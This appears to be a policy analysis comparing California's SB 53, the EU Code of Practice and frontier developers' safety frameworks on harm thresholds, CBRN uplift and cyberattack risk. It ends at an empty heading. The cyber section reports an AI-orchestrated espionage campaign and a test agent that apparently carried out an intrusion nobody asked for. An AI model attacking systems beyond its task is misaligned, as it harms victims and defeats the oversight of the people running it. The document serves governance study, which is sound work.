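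Google defines its misuse levels in terms of additional "expected harm at severe scale", which further complicates the comparison. Expected harm normally means the amount of harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 5,000 people from 1% to 2%. The additional expected harm is only 50 deaths a year (0.01 × 5,000). SB 53, however, treats the size of the incident and the likelihood of the risk as separate conditions. The attack easily passes the casualty threshold, so the remaining question is whether the risk is foreseeable and material.

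A measure of expected harm can also count risks that California's threshold excludes. If a model leads to 100 additional attacks that each kill five people, the expected harm is 500 deaths, but no single incident meets California's threshold. Google's wording supports this expected-harm reading, but it could also mean only that severe events become more likely, which would be closer to SB 53's approach.

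Meta's definition has no numbers either. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2 of 7 April 2026, defines catastrophic outcomes as having "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful impacts on humanity". For cyberattacks, it refers to "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". To fall within the framework, a risk must meet four criteria:

- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a path to the outcome and simulate it.
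- **Catastrophic:** the effects would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody could currently cause the outcome as described, for instance at that scale or cost, without general-purpose AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the effects immediately, or no feasible remedy would prevent them.

Meta acknowledges that these criteria exclude some catastrophic harms, such as those that unfold gradually or that people can partly remedy, and says it handles them through other safety processes. SB 53 has no equivalent of the last two criteria. If a single toxic release slowly disables 80 people whom prompt treatment could have saved, the injuries count under the statute but may fall outside Meta's framework. A developer's other criteria can raise its effective threshold, so mapping severity requires comparing those criteria as well as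 casualty figures.

xAI started with figures closer to California's. The February 2025 draft of its Risk Management Framework focused on risks of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. The financial figure is the same as SB 53's, but the draft's casualty figure counts only deaths.

### Three cases under the different definitions

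The following incidents illustrate the differences. In each, we assume that the risk was foreseeable and material, that the model's developer materially contributed to it, and that none of SB 53's exclusions applies.

1. A small group uses a model's expert-level assistance to make a chemical weapon and releases it in a shopping centre. Sixty people suffer serious injuries and nobody dies.
2. Another group uses such assistance to carry out a biological attack that kills 400 people.
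3. A model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack on a payment network and destroys data and equipment worth $5 billion.

| Definition | 60 serious injuries | 400 deaths | $5 billion in property losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Code of Practice | In scope; no minimum harm | In scope; no minimum harm | In scope; no minimum harm |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Too small | Too small | Too small |
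| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Below the printed figures, but included through SB 53's definition | Counts | Counts |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | Too small | Too small | Too small |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | Unclear; perhaps "significant" | Unclear; "significant" or "severe" | Unclear; no lower level for cyber |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | Doubtful | Probably counts | Probably counts |
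| xAI, draft of February 2025 | Too small, because nobody died | Counts | Counts if the network is critical infrastructure |

The shopping-centre attack shows differences that comparing death tolls would miss. It clearly meets California's threshold, but only because the statute counts serious injuries together with deaths. OpenAI's compliance framework covers it, but readers have to trace the definition of "systemic" back to the statute to find this out. Google could treat it as significant harm, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

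The 400 deaths are eight times California's figure but fall short of the thousands in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, unless enough survivors are gravely injured to make up the difference. Anthropic's plain-meaning definition probably excludes the attack too. An attack of this kind could shake a government, but "fundamental destabilization of global systems" suggests something much worse. Either company might still address the attack, but its voluntary definition alone gives no reason to think it assessed the risk for SB 53's purposes.

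For the cyberattack, the kind of loss matters as well as the amount. The Preparedness Framework refers to "economic damage", which could include lost income and disrupted trade, whereas SB 53 refers to property. OpenAI's voluntary definition therefore covers more kinds of loss than the statute but requires a far larger loss.

The table leaves out Anthropic's compliance framework because the company describes it as a framework for statutory requirements. Anthropic's voluntary definition therefore shouldn't decide any of these cases, and the company's entry shows only the result of relying on the voluntary policy alone. The European entries mean only that a signatory must assess the risk, which it may still judge acceptable.

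### Capability thresholds set for a larger harm

Developers derive their capability thresholds from the disasters they want to prevent, so rewriting the definition is not enough to complete the mapping. A model may stay below a threshold based on a disaster with thousands of deaths and still be able to help someone injure 60 people. The company can then report that its model has reached no dangerous threshold even though it has missed a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

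The most important fault to look for in a severity mapping is a mismatch between a company's definition of severe harm and the thresholds and tests it applies. A company can introduce this mismatch without bad faith by updating its definition to match the statute but keeping capability thresholds, tests and pass marks from before the law existed.

A difference in casualty figures doesn't always require a different capability threshold. Someone who can make and release a contagious pathogen may have little control over whether it kills 60 people or 60,000, so one threshold could cover both outcomes. With a chemical weapon, the toll depends more on how much of the agent the attackers can make and how well they disperse it, so a model might help with a small attack well before it could help with a large one. A developer that keeps its old thresholds should explain which case it thinks applies.

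A reader can check for the fault with the public documents:

1. **Trace the harm term.** Find the word that gives the capability threshold its scale, such as "severe" or "catastrophic", and see how the same document defines it. Don't import the definition from another of the company's documents.
2. **Look at the scenarios if there are no numbers.** Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons whose potential damage is "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. A model could be well below that threshold and still help with an attack that SB 53 covers.
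3. **Try a small legal case.** Take an incident just above 50 casualties or $1 billion and ask which threshold would alert the company before it happened. A lower tier may cover it even if the main threshold doesn't.
4. **Read what happens below the lowest threshold.** A company that continues to assess smaller legal risks has less of a problem than one that treats the model as acceptable.
5. **Compare versions.** If the harm definition has changed and the thresholds haven't, look for an explanation of why the old thresholds still work.

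Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Under a strict reading of the company's footnote, even that threshold covers only harm on a global scale. But the practical gap is smaller than the wording suggests, because Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving the protections it already applies at this level, including automated filters, access controls and measures against model theft. These safeguards can protect against a 60-casualty attack as well as a larger one, though the company would still need to assess whether they are adequate for the smaller attack.

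Google has a clearer gap on the fourth check. Google DeepMind considers a model acceptable for further development and deployment if it reaches none of the framework's capability levels, reasoning that such a model shouldn't be able to contribute substantially to significant or severe risk scenarios. But the only level for cyberattacks concerns severe harm, so a model that could cause significant but not severe harm would be considered acceptable. If a $5 billion attack counts as significant but not severe, Google's framework could allow a risk that SB 53 classes as catastrophic.

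Google's "alert thresholds" don't solve this. They warn that a model is approaching a Critical Capability Level, which gives the company time to prepare before its next assessment, but that level still concerns severe harm. Google says it may add Tracked Capability Levels for other risks. One for cyber would close the gap if Google also explained how much harm that level covers.

OpenAI's thresholds are harder to judge. In its compliance framework, tiers 2 and 3 for CBRN repeat the Preparedness Framework's "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical capability almost word for word. The harm required by the definition fell from thousands of casualties to more than 50 deaths, but the thresholds did not change. They therefore look too high for the new definition, although tier 2 doesn't specify a death toll. OpenAI places a model in that tier if it gives novices meaningful help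 in creating "known biological or chemical threats", which could include a weapon that injures 60 people.

The severity threshold OpenAI applies in practice therefore depends on how it tests for tier 2. If its evaluations cover only agents capable of killing thousands, OpenAI is still using the old threshold, even though its definition appears to match the law. If they also cover smaller chemical attacks, the unchanged wording is harmless. Each model's system card is the place to check this, because the agents and attack scenarios tested are better evidence of the threshold than the tier's name.

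## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Legal definitions and developers' risk categories match more closely for chemical and biological weapons than for any other risk. OpenAI took the CBRN definition in its Frontier Governance Framework almost word for word from the Code of Practice. The remaining differences concern who receives the model's help, whether the weapon is already known, how a developer measures the help, and whether radiological and nuclear weapons have a threshold.

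### Who receives help, and with which weapon

SB 53, as quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, covers a model that provides "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon. On the most natural reading, "expert-level" describes the help, not the person who receives it, so a model could meet the test by coaching a student through a synthesis or by solving a production problem for a professional chemist.

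The Code covers more activities than SB 53, which mentions only the creation and release of a weapon. The Code also includes help with acquiring one, such as advice on stealing it. It includes accidents too, so a signatory has to consider the risk that a model helps a legitimate laboratory alter a virus that then escapes. SB 53's entry applies to that case only if the virus counts as a weapon.

OpenAI divides CBRN capability into three tiers. A Tier 1 model is hardly more useful than a search engine, or it lowers barriers for experts. A Tier 2 model gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A Tier 3 model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or it can complete the whole production cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention once connected to tools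 and equipment.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, defines the two thresholds that Anthropic's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. Like the earlier CBRN-3 threshold, CB-1 concerns significant help for people with basic technical training, but it covers only chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic suggests there are hundreds of such specialists.

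Meta lists three catastrophic outcomes, labelled CB 1 to CB 3. In CB 1, known, medium-impact weapons spread to people of low or moderate skill. In CB 2, high-impact weapons equivalent to known agents spread to highly skilled people. In CB 3, someone develops high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities. Meta rates a model as high risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to a scenario that leads to one of these outcomes.

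Google DeepMind classifies the people a model might help by their resources instead of their skill. Its critical level and its lower tracked level both concern help for "low to medium resourced actors" in "reference scenarios", and differ mainly in how much harm could follow. The framework doesn't list the scenarios.

Leaving aside the amount of harm, the thresholds line up as follows:

| | Novice, known agent | Expert, known agent | Expert, new agent |
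|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Code of Practice | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| OpenAI | Tier 2 | Apparently only Tier 1 | Tier 3 |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | No threshold | CB-2 |
| Meta | CB 1 | CB 2, for high-impact agents | CB 3, for biological agents |
| Google DeepMind | Depends on resources and harm | Depends on resources and harm | Depends on resources and harm |

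The mapping is weakest when an expert works with a known agent. If a model shows a trained chemist how to produce a known nerve agent in much larger quantities, it provides expert-level assistance under SB 53, and under the Code it could significantly increase the impact of an attack. But because the chemist is not a novice and the agent is not new, the model reaches neither of OpenAI's upper tiers and neither of Anthropic's thresholds. Meta defines an outcome for this situation.

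OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that a model able to help the chemist would already have passed the novice threshold, so safeguards would be in place. That is plausible but not certain, because a novice needs every step explained and help making up for missing laboratory skills, while an expert may need only the answer to one hard question. A developer that relies on this argument should show that its novice tests would catch a model that can help an expert.

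OpenAI's Tier 2 also mentions only the creation of a threat. If someone already has a toxic chemical and a model gives them expert advice on dispersing it, SB 53's reference to "release" applies, but Tier 2's wording doesn't. Meta comes closer to covering this case, with a scenario in which people of low or moderate skill learn to increase the impact of otherwise low-impact attacks.

### What the help is compared with

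Uplift is the extra help a model gives, so its size depends on what the person could have done without the model. The Code's CBRN entry gives no starting point for this comparison. SB 53 and the developers use several:

| Where it applies | The comparison | Does it change with time? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's exclusion | Public information from sources other than foundation models | Yes |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 | No |
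| Google DeepMind, misuse levels | A world without generative AI | Yes |
| Meta, "net new" criterion | Existing tools and resources without general-purpose AI | Yes |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | For example, only the best AI models of 2023 | No, as far as AI is concerned |

The choice of baseline can decide the result. In a hypothetical example, a small team trying to make a particular agent would succeed in 2 attempts out of 100 with the tools of 2021. With today's manuals and websites but no generative AI, it would succeed in 6. The best AI models of 2023 would raise this to 14, and a new model would raise it to 16.

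The new model therefore adds 14 percentage points over OpenAI's baseline, 10 over Google's or Meta's, and 2 over Anthropic's. If all four companies treated an increase of five points as significant, the model's contribution would be significant at every company except Anthropic. CB-2 depends on whether the model can replace a specialist, not on a success rate, but there too, the more capability a company attributes to older AI, the less it attributes to the new model.

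OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 has an advantage over comparing each model with the one before. Under that comparison, every release might add too little to count as dangerous, even after the total had become large. Because 2021 comes before the current generation of chatbots, OpenAI can't subtract the help they already provide when it assesses a new model.

The 2021 baseline becomes outdated as new information is published. If a university publishes a detailed method in 2025 and a model repeats it, the model provides something that nobody could find in 2021, even though anyone can now read it. OpenAI's Tier 1 compares the model with publicly available information and gives no year, so a model that repeats the university's method could fit both Tier 1 and the tier that uses the 2021 baseline. It is also unclear whether "tools available in 2021" means a search engine of that year or the web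 pages it could find then.

Google's and Meta's baselines avoid the problem of the date but are becoming harder to test, because researchers have to keep the group without generative AI away from chatbots, search engines that write AI answers, and the growing number of AI-generated web pages. SB 53 is ambiguous about such pages. If someone posts a chatbot's instructions on a website, the website is literally a source other than a foundation model, so a developer could claim the exclusion, though this would defeat the purpose of leaving foundation models out of the comparison.

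SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information also requires the developer to compare the model's output with what public sources contain. An experiment might show that novices with a model succeed no more often than novices with a search engine. This would be evidence that the risk isn't material, but it wouldn't establish the exclusion, because the experiment measures how often novices succeed rather than whether the model's information is public.

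Google considers other companies' models at a later stage, when it decides whether to release a model that has reached a misuse level. It may still release the model if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, which depends partly on what other publicly available models can do. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk.

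That reasoning is sensible as an estimate of the difference one release makes, but it fits SB 53 badly, because the exclusion for public information doesn't cover information available only from a rival's model. Google could still argue that its model wouldn't "materially contribute" to harm that would happen anyway. But if every developer argued this, a danger that all their models shared wouldn't count against any of them.

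### Radiological and nuclear weapons

OpenAI's CBRN category includes all four kinds of weapon, as both legal regimes do, but its Tiers 2 and 3 mention only biological and chemical threats. The company says it builds safeguards mainly against those two and prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could do the most harm.

OpenAI gives two reasons for treating nuclear weapons differently. The knowledge needed to build a working weapon is extensive and secret, so nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. A builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot can't supply.

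These reasons are good for nuclear bombs but much weaker for radiological weapons, to which OpenAI also applies them. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It needs no fissile material or secret bomb design, and hospitals and industry routinely use radioactive sources. Such a weapon might kill few people but still exceed SB 53's threshold through injuries or contaminated property. OpenAI says it will continue to develop threat models for both kinds of weapon, but until it adds a threshold, its tiers do not describe a model that is dangerous with respect to either kind.

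Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy, but says the tiered system in its Frontier Compliance Framework covers all four kinds of CBRN weapons. A result under CB-1 or CB-2 therefore can't be Anthropic's entire CBRN assessment under the law.

None of Meta's three outcomes is radiological or nuclear, though Meta can add risks that meet its general criteria. Google's category covers all four weapon types, but outsiders can't tell whether any of its unlisted reference scenarios involves a radiological or nuclear weapon.

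Governments are the obvious partners for assessing nuclear risks because they hold the secret information. A government laboratory could question a model about weapon design and tell the developer only whether the answers were dangerous. OpenAI says it will work with national security stakeholders on how best to assess these risks. Meta, without mentioning nuclear weapons, says that work on certain types of catastrophic risk necessarily involves government officials, who have the needed expertise.

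Such a partnership would fill the gap in a mapping only if the developer said what happens when the government reports a dangerous result. For radiological threats, developers have less reason to wait, because they could test much of the relevant assistance with unclassified material.

### A chemical agent that could injure 80 people

Suppose someone with a year of university chemistry asks a model for help making a known toxic agent. The model assembles a procedure and explains why two attempts failed and how to correct them. The person could then make enough of the agent to seriously injure 80 people, though probably not to kill anyone. No public source offers comparable help, and the developer can foresee a material risk of this happening.

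The table classifies this case and a variation in which the model gives equally good help with a radiological device that could cause the same injuries.

| Law or framework | Chemical agent | Radiological device |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Code of Practice | CBRN risk, which a signatory must assess | The same |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Tier 2 | In the category, but outside the wording of Tiers 2 and 3 |
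| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Probably the tracked level | Probably the tracked level |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Doubtful; CB-1 requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | No threshold |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Covered | Covered |
| Meta, version 2 | Probably CB 1 | No listed outcome |

Under SB 53, the injuries count even without deaths. The diagnosis of the failed attempts is the best evidence of expert-level assistance, because a person would otherwise need an experienced chemist for it. The diagnosis also makes the exclusion harder to use. If a manual contained the procedure, the developer could exclude the procedure, but the manual probably wouldn't explain this person's particular mistakes.

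The case is harder to place in OpenAI's tiers than the table suggests. OpenAI's examples of Tier 2 include help that resembles talking to an expert and enables successful troubleshooting, which fits the case. But its examples of Tier 1 include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and troubleshooting of common failures. The case belongs in Tier 2 because the help enables a novice to succeed. If OpenAI's testers saw only the written answers, they might place the model in Tier 1 and miss a risk that SB 53 covers.

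Google's classification depends on whether it would call 80 injuries "significant" or "severe". Meta's depends on the meaning of "medium-impact". Meta's general criteria for a catastrophe might exclude 80 injuries, but it lists medium-impact weapons among its catastrophic outcomes, so it presumably doesn't reserve "catastrophic" for the largest attacks.

### How developers report their findings

Developers report test results against their own thresholds, so readers have to translate the results into legal terms. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic describes the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 as providing limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons.

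The Opus 5 result suggests that the model can give a novice something like expert-level assistance, but it doesn't prove this, because developers sometimes apply a threshold as a precaution. OpenAI, for example, says it has treated models as crossing a threshold without direct evidence when it couldn't rule out that they had. A CB-1 result alone doesn't establish whether releasing the model creates a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because that also depends on how well the safeguards work.

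Meta gives an unusually concrete example of how good safeguards must be. For a model above its lowest risk rating, the criteria for release include safe responses or refusals to at least 80% of the questions in BioTIER, a test about information that could support biological weapons. Under adversarial attack, the required share drops to 40%. A model could therefore meet this part of the standard while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of the questions under attack, though Meta also requires other evidence.

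CB-2 results need particular care because Anthropic has changed the threshold. In version 3.0 of its policy, the test was whether a model could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. In version 3.3, of May 2026, the test was whether it could replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas, a third-party tracker of company policies. But the new wording sets a higher bar for capability, because a model can help a team significantly without replacing anyone. Anthropic has also lowered the bar for harm, from potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19 in version 3.0 to damage comparable to it or worse in version 3.4.

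In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model didn't reach CB-2, though it found the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That comes close to the Code's wording about significantly increasing the impact that malicious actors can achieve. A signatory therefore has to assess such uplift as part of the CBRN risk even when the model stays below CB-2.

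Anthropic later decided, after human-run and automated tests, that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2. In an independent review, MCNAIR points out how much this decision depends on human-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of was an RNA design task from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card of May 2026. Outsiders can seldom repeat studies that need teams of specialists, so they have to rely heavily on Anthropic's own account of how close its models are to the threshold.

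## Cyberattacks with and without a human in charge

California's SB 53 and the Code of Practice differ more over cyberattacks than over weapons. For weapons, SB 53 covers the expert help a model gives a human attacker, but for cyberattacks it covers only what a model does with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" (quoted from AGORA's copy). The Code's cyber-offence risk covers attacks that a model enables people to carry out, and developers built their cyber categories mainly around the same kind of help. A company can therefore test thoroughly for cyber risks and still learn little about the cyber risk that SB 53 lists.

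### What counts as meaningful oversight

The statute defines neither "cyberattack" nor "meaningful". The condition is strict, because any one meaningful form of human involvement takes an attack outside the clause. The human can apparently be anyone, including the attacker, so a criminal who reads an agent's plan, corrects it and approves each intrusion has supervised the attack. Oddly, this makes SB 53 least likely to cover the attacks that criminals supervise most carefully.

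A court could avoid this result by reading "oversight" as a check against harm, which a criminal doesn't provide. The legislature's findings give this reading some support because they list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers from "malicious uses and malfunctions". In its analysis of the nearly final bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also described state-sponsored and other malicious groups using models for large attacks.

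The drafting history, however, supports the narrower reading, which excludes help to human attackers. The committee's earlier analysis shows that the July bill also covered assisting in a cyberattack, so a court that counted such help would restore something the legislature removed. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* shortens the clause to "autonomous cyberattack". This fits the narrower reading but is slightly too narrow, because the clause may also cover an agent with a careless supervisor.

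Starting an agent can't be enough to count as oversight, because somebody starts almost every agent and the clause would then cover almost nothing. A more workable test is whether a person knew enough about what the agent was doing, early enough, to stop it. An operator who approves 300 requests in an hour has 12 seconds for each and is probably not meaningfully supervising. An operator who reads a summary each morning of attacks that finished overnight probably isn't either. But an operator who makes only three decisions may be supervising if those decisions include whether to use stolen passwords and whether to encrypt the victim's files.

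One campaign can include both human-directed and autonomous conduct. Criminals might choose the first victim and negotiate the ransom while an AI agent spreads to networks that nobody selected. Because the clause concerns the model's conduct, it makes sense to examine the step that caused the damage.

A developer's automated monitoring doesn't clearly count as oversight either, because the statute refers to human oversight. Staff who review a suspicious session three days later have reviewed it too late to supervise it.

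A capability test can't establish whether a human will be in charge of an attack, because that depends on how someone uses the model. A developer should therefore assume that some users won't supervise the model, and should assess any model that can complete an attack alone as if no human will be in charge. Agents can also attack without anyone asking them to. OpenAI's own test agent did this in an intrusion that led state attorneys general (2026) to threaten action against the company.

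### What the developers' cyber thresholds cover

Like the Code, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks. It places SB 53's other unsupervised crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft) under loss of control, but not cyberattacks. A crude agent that launches a cyberattack on its own therefore fits neither category well. SB 53's definition still covers this case, so the main risk is that nobody designs a test for it.

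OpenAI grades cyber capability in three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** The model gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help to active operations that use known methods.
- **Tier 2:** The model gives small organizations substantial uplift by removing bottlenecks to larger operations. It might automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.
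- **Tier 3:** With tools, the model can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. Alternatively, it can plan and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal.

The second route into Tier 3 is the closest match to California's clause. The first is a weaker match than it looks, because finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it isn't a cyberattack until a person or a model uses the exploit.

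The upper tiers also depend on how well defended the target is and how novel the attack is, neither of which matters under SB 53. For example, an unsupervised agent might attack 2,500 clinics with outdated software in one night and destroy $500,000 worth of data and equipment at each. The loss would be $1.25 billion, which is above California's threshold if the attacks count as one incident. Yet Tier 2 might not include this agent. The agent scales up existing attacks, as OpenAI's examples for that tier describe, but it lacks the technical novelty those examples also mention. OpenAI could cover such cases by testing agents against large numbers of weak targets as well as a few strong ones.

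Google DeepMind has one cyber level, which a model reaches if it provides enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Google treats this as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm. This definition includes a criminal who launches an agent and leaves it to run unsupervised, so the level can cover some of what SB 53 lists. The definition doesn't include an attack that an honest user's agent carries out without being asked, which Google would have to address through its separate work on misalignment.

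An older version of Google's level was easier to check than the unquantified "severe scale", because outsiders could at least argue about whether a model met a numerical threshold. That version referred to cutting the overall cost or resources of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, according to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card that the committee quoted in July 2025.

Meta lists three cyber outcomes, each involving large-scale casualties or significant financial loss:

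- **Cyber 1:** The model substantially lowers the barrier to an attack, or its cost. Meta's scenario is the compromise of a network with typical security for its kind, for example to demand a ransom or steal a company's critical intellectual property.
- **Cyber 2:** The model automatically finds and reliably exploits critical zero-day vulnerabilities in popular software. In the scenario, finding them would take human experts a month or more on average.
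- **Cyber 3:** The model scales up fraud, extortion and scams, such as schemes in which the scammer builds a false relationship with the victim.

Meta's "typical security" matches SB 53 better than OpenAI's hardened targets, since it could include the clinics. Meta has no condition about human oversight, so its first two outcomes cover attacks with and without a human in charge. Cyber 3 mostly covers fraud rather than cyberattacks. SB 53 could cover it as extortion or theft by false pretence, but those entries have the same oversight condition, which would usually exclude a scam centre with human managers. Thousands of separate frauds would also be hard to describe as a single incident.

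Anthropic covers cyber risk in its compliance framework instead of its voluntary policy, and it also limits who can use its strongest models. In June 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, it released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners only and Claude Fable 5 more widely with added cyber safeguards. Vetting directly addresses the Code's concern about malicious users. It does less to address unsupervised agents, because a trustworthy partner can still run an agent without supervision.

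| Developer's threshold | SB 53's cyberattack clause | The Code's cyber-offence risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 1: public exploit information | No | No, or hardly |
| OpenAI, Tier 1: help with active operations | No | Yes, if the attacks are large and sophisticated |
| OpenAI, Tier 2: uplift to small organizations | No, if people run the attack | Yes |
| OpenAI, Tier 2: automated attacks | Yes, if unsupervised | Yes |
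| OpenAI, Tier 3: zero-day exploits | Only if the model also uses them unsupervised | Yes |
| OpenAI, Tier 3: attacks from a high-level goal | Yes, if unsupervised | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Yes, if the attacker leaves the model unsupervised | Yes |
| Meta, Cyber 1 and Cyber 2 | Yes, if unsupervised | Yes |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | No; perhaps the theft and extortion entries | Mostly no |

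The table assumes that SB 53's other conditions are met. Because the Code requires sophistication, the clinic attack could fall under SB 53 but be a doubtful case of cyber offence in Europe.

### High, Critical and GPT-6 Astra

Tiers 2 and 3 correspond to the High and Critical levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, with very similar wording. The lower severity threshold in OpenAI's compliance framework therefore raises the same doubt as it does for CBRN. The doubt is stronger here because an attacker can often choose how many companies to hit, so a model may be able to cause a $1 billion loss long before it could cause a loss of hundreds of billions.

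In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. If the two documents match as closely as their wording suggests, Astra is also legally a Tier 3 model, meaning that its capabilities "could pose" a catastrophic risk under SB 53. OpenAI has not thereby admitted that the released model poses such a risk, because safeguards may make the harm unlikely and the designation may be a precaution. The "Critical" label also doesn't replace the risk summary in the transparency report.

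Tier 3 is the highest cyber tier in OpenAI's May 2026 framework. The European Code requires developers to define a tier that their model hasn't reached, so with Astra in Tier 3, OpenAI would need to add a fourth.

### A $3 billion ransomware campaign

A criminal group uses a model to find weaknesses in 300 companies and write the software that locks their files. Its members choose every victim and approve every intrusion. The companies lose an average of $10 million each, or $3 billion in total.

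SB 53 doesn't cover this campaign, even if all the losses count as property loss and a court treats the campaign as one incident, because people were in charge throughout. Calling it extortion wouldn't change that, since the statute covers extortion only when no human is in charge. The campaign probably wouldn't be a reportable "critical safety incident" either. That definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, which excludes the campaign for the same reason, and its other three entries concern stolen or altered model weights, loss of control, and models that deceive their developer.

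If the group had given the agent a list of companies and waited for the payments, SB 53 would treat the case very differently, even though the victims and the loss would be the same. The change would matter much less in Europe, because a signatory of the Code has to assess both versions.

OpenAI's Tier 2 describes the criminals' position well. Meta's Cyber 1 does too, if the model makes the campaign much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI. Google's level applies if $3 billion counts as "severe".

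### A port, an agent and the price of downtime

In the second case, a saboteur tells an agent to disrupt a port operator, then leaves the agent to act on its own. The agent damages $200 million worth of equipment and data. The shutdown costs another $1.4 billion in lost business. The port operator, whose systems the agent disabled, loses $900 million of that. Shipping companies and factories lose the other $500 million because their goods don't arrive, though their own systems still work.

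Nobody supervised the attack, so the result turns on the phrase "damage to, or loss of, property":

| Reading of the phrase | Amount that counts | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged or destroyed equipment and data | $200 million | No |
| The same, plus the operator's loss of use of its disabled systems | $1.1 billion | Yes |
| All economic loss | $1.6 billion | Yes |

The narrowest reading fits the ordinary meaning of "property", which doesn't include a sale that a company only hoped to make. The law firm Goodwin (2025) summarises the test as "property damage". The legislature also replaced the July bill's phrase "damage to rights in money or property". The new wording doesn't mention money, which makes it harder to argue that lost revenue counts by itself.

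However, the statute's exclusion of lost equity value supports a broader reading of "property", because the exclusion would be largely unnecessary if the word covered only broken machines and deleted files. The legislature could have excluded lost income in the same sentence, but didn't. The instruction to construe the act liberally also supports the broader reading.

The middle reading seems the most defensible. A company whose systems are locked has temporarily lost the use of its property, and its lost earnings are one way to value that loss. The factories waiting for parts have lost business without losing the use of anything they own. But "loss of property" may require something more permanent than a week's outage, and a court could reasonably count only $200 million.

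OpenAI's wording, "$1 billion of property damages or losses", is looser than the statute's. "Losses" could be read separately from "property", in which case all $1.6 billion counts. Meta's "significant financial loss" and the Code's definition don't have this problem with downtime.

A developer would do best to count all economic loss when deciding which attacks to study. The tests are much the same whether or not a court would count all of it, and a model that can halt a port for a week is worth assessing either way. The developer can leave the legal question of which losses count until someone has to decide whether an actual incident was reportable.

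### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a small number of them (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*). Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with humans stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, but the case is a good test of its wording.

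The campaign probably had meaningful human oversight and so falls outside the clause. The operators approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it and decided what data to take. Those decisions came before the harm and could have prevented it. The agent did up to 90% of the work, but the share of work is the wrong measure of oversight. The best argument that the campaign lacked meaningful oversight is that the model sent thousands of requests, often several a second, and nobody could have followed them individually.

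The campaign is hard to fit under SB 53 for other reasons too. Spies who copy a file leave the original in place, so it is unclear how much property the victim has lost. Intrusions at several organizations also may not count as a single incident.

The case fits the Code much better because the attackers were capable, the targets were important, and the model increased what a team could do. It also closely matches Meta's scenario of comprehensive theft of intellectual property. It is an imperfect match for OpenAI's Tier 2, whose examples include long, stealthy campaigns but whose description refers to uplift for "small organizations". A state-backed group is not a small organization, so if OpenAI means to cover such groups below Tier 3, it should drop the word "small".

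### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

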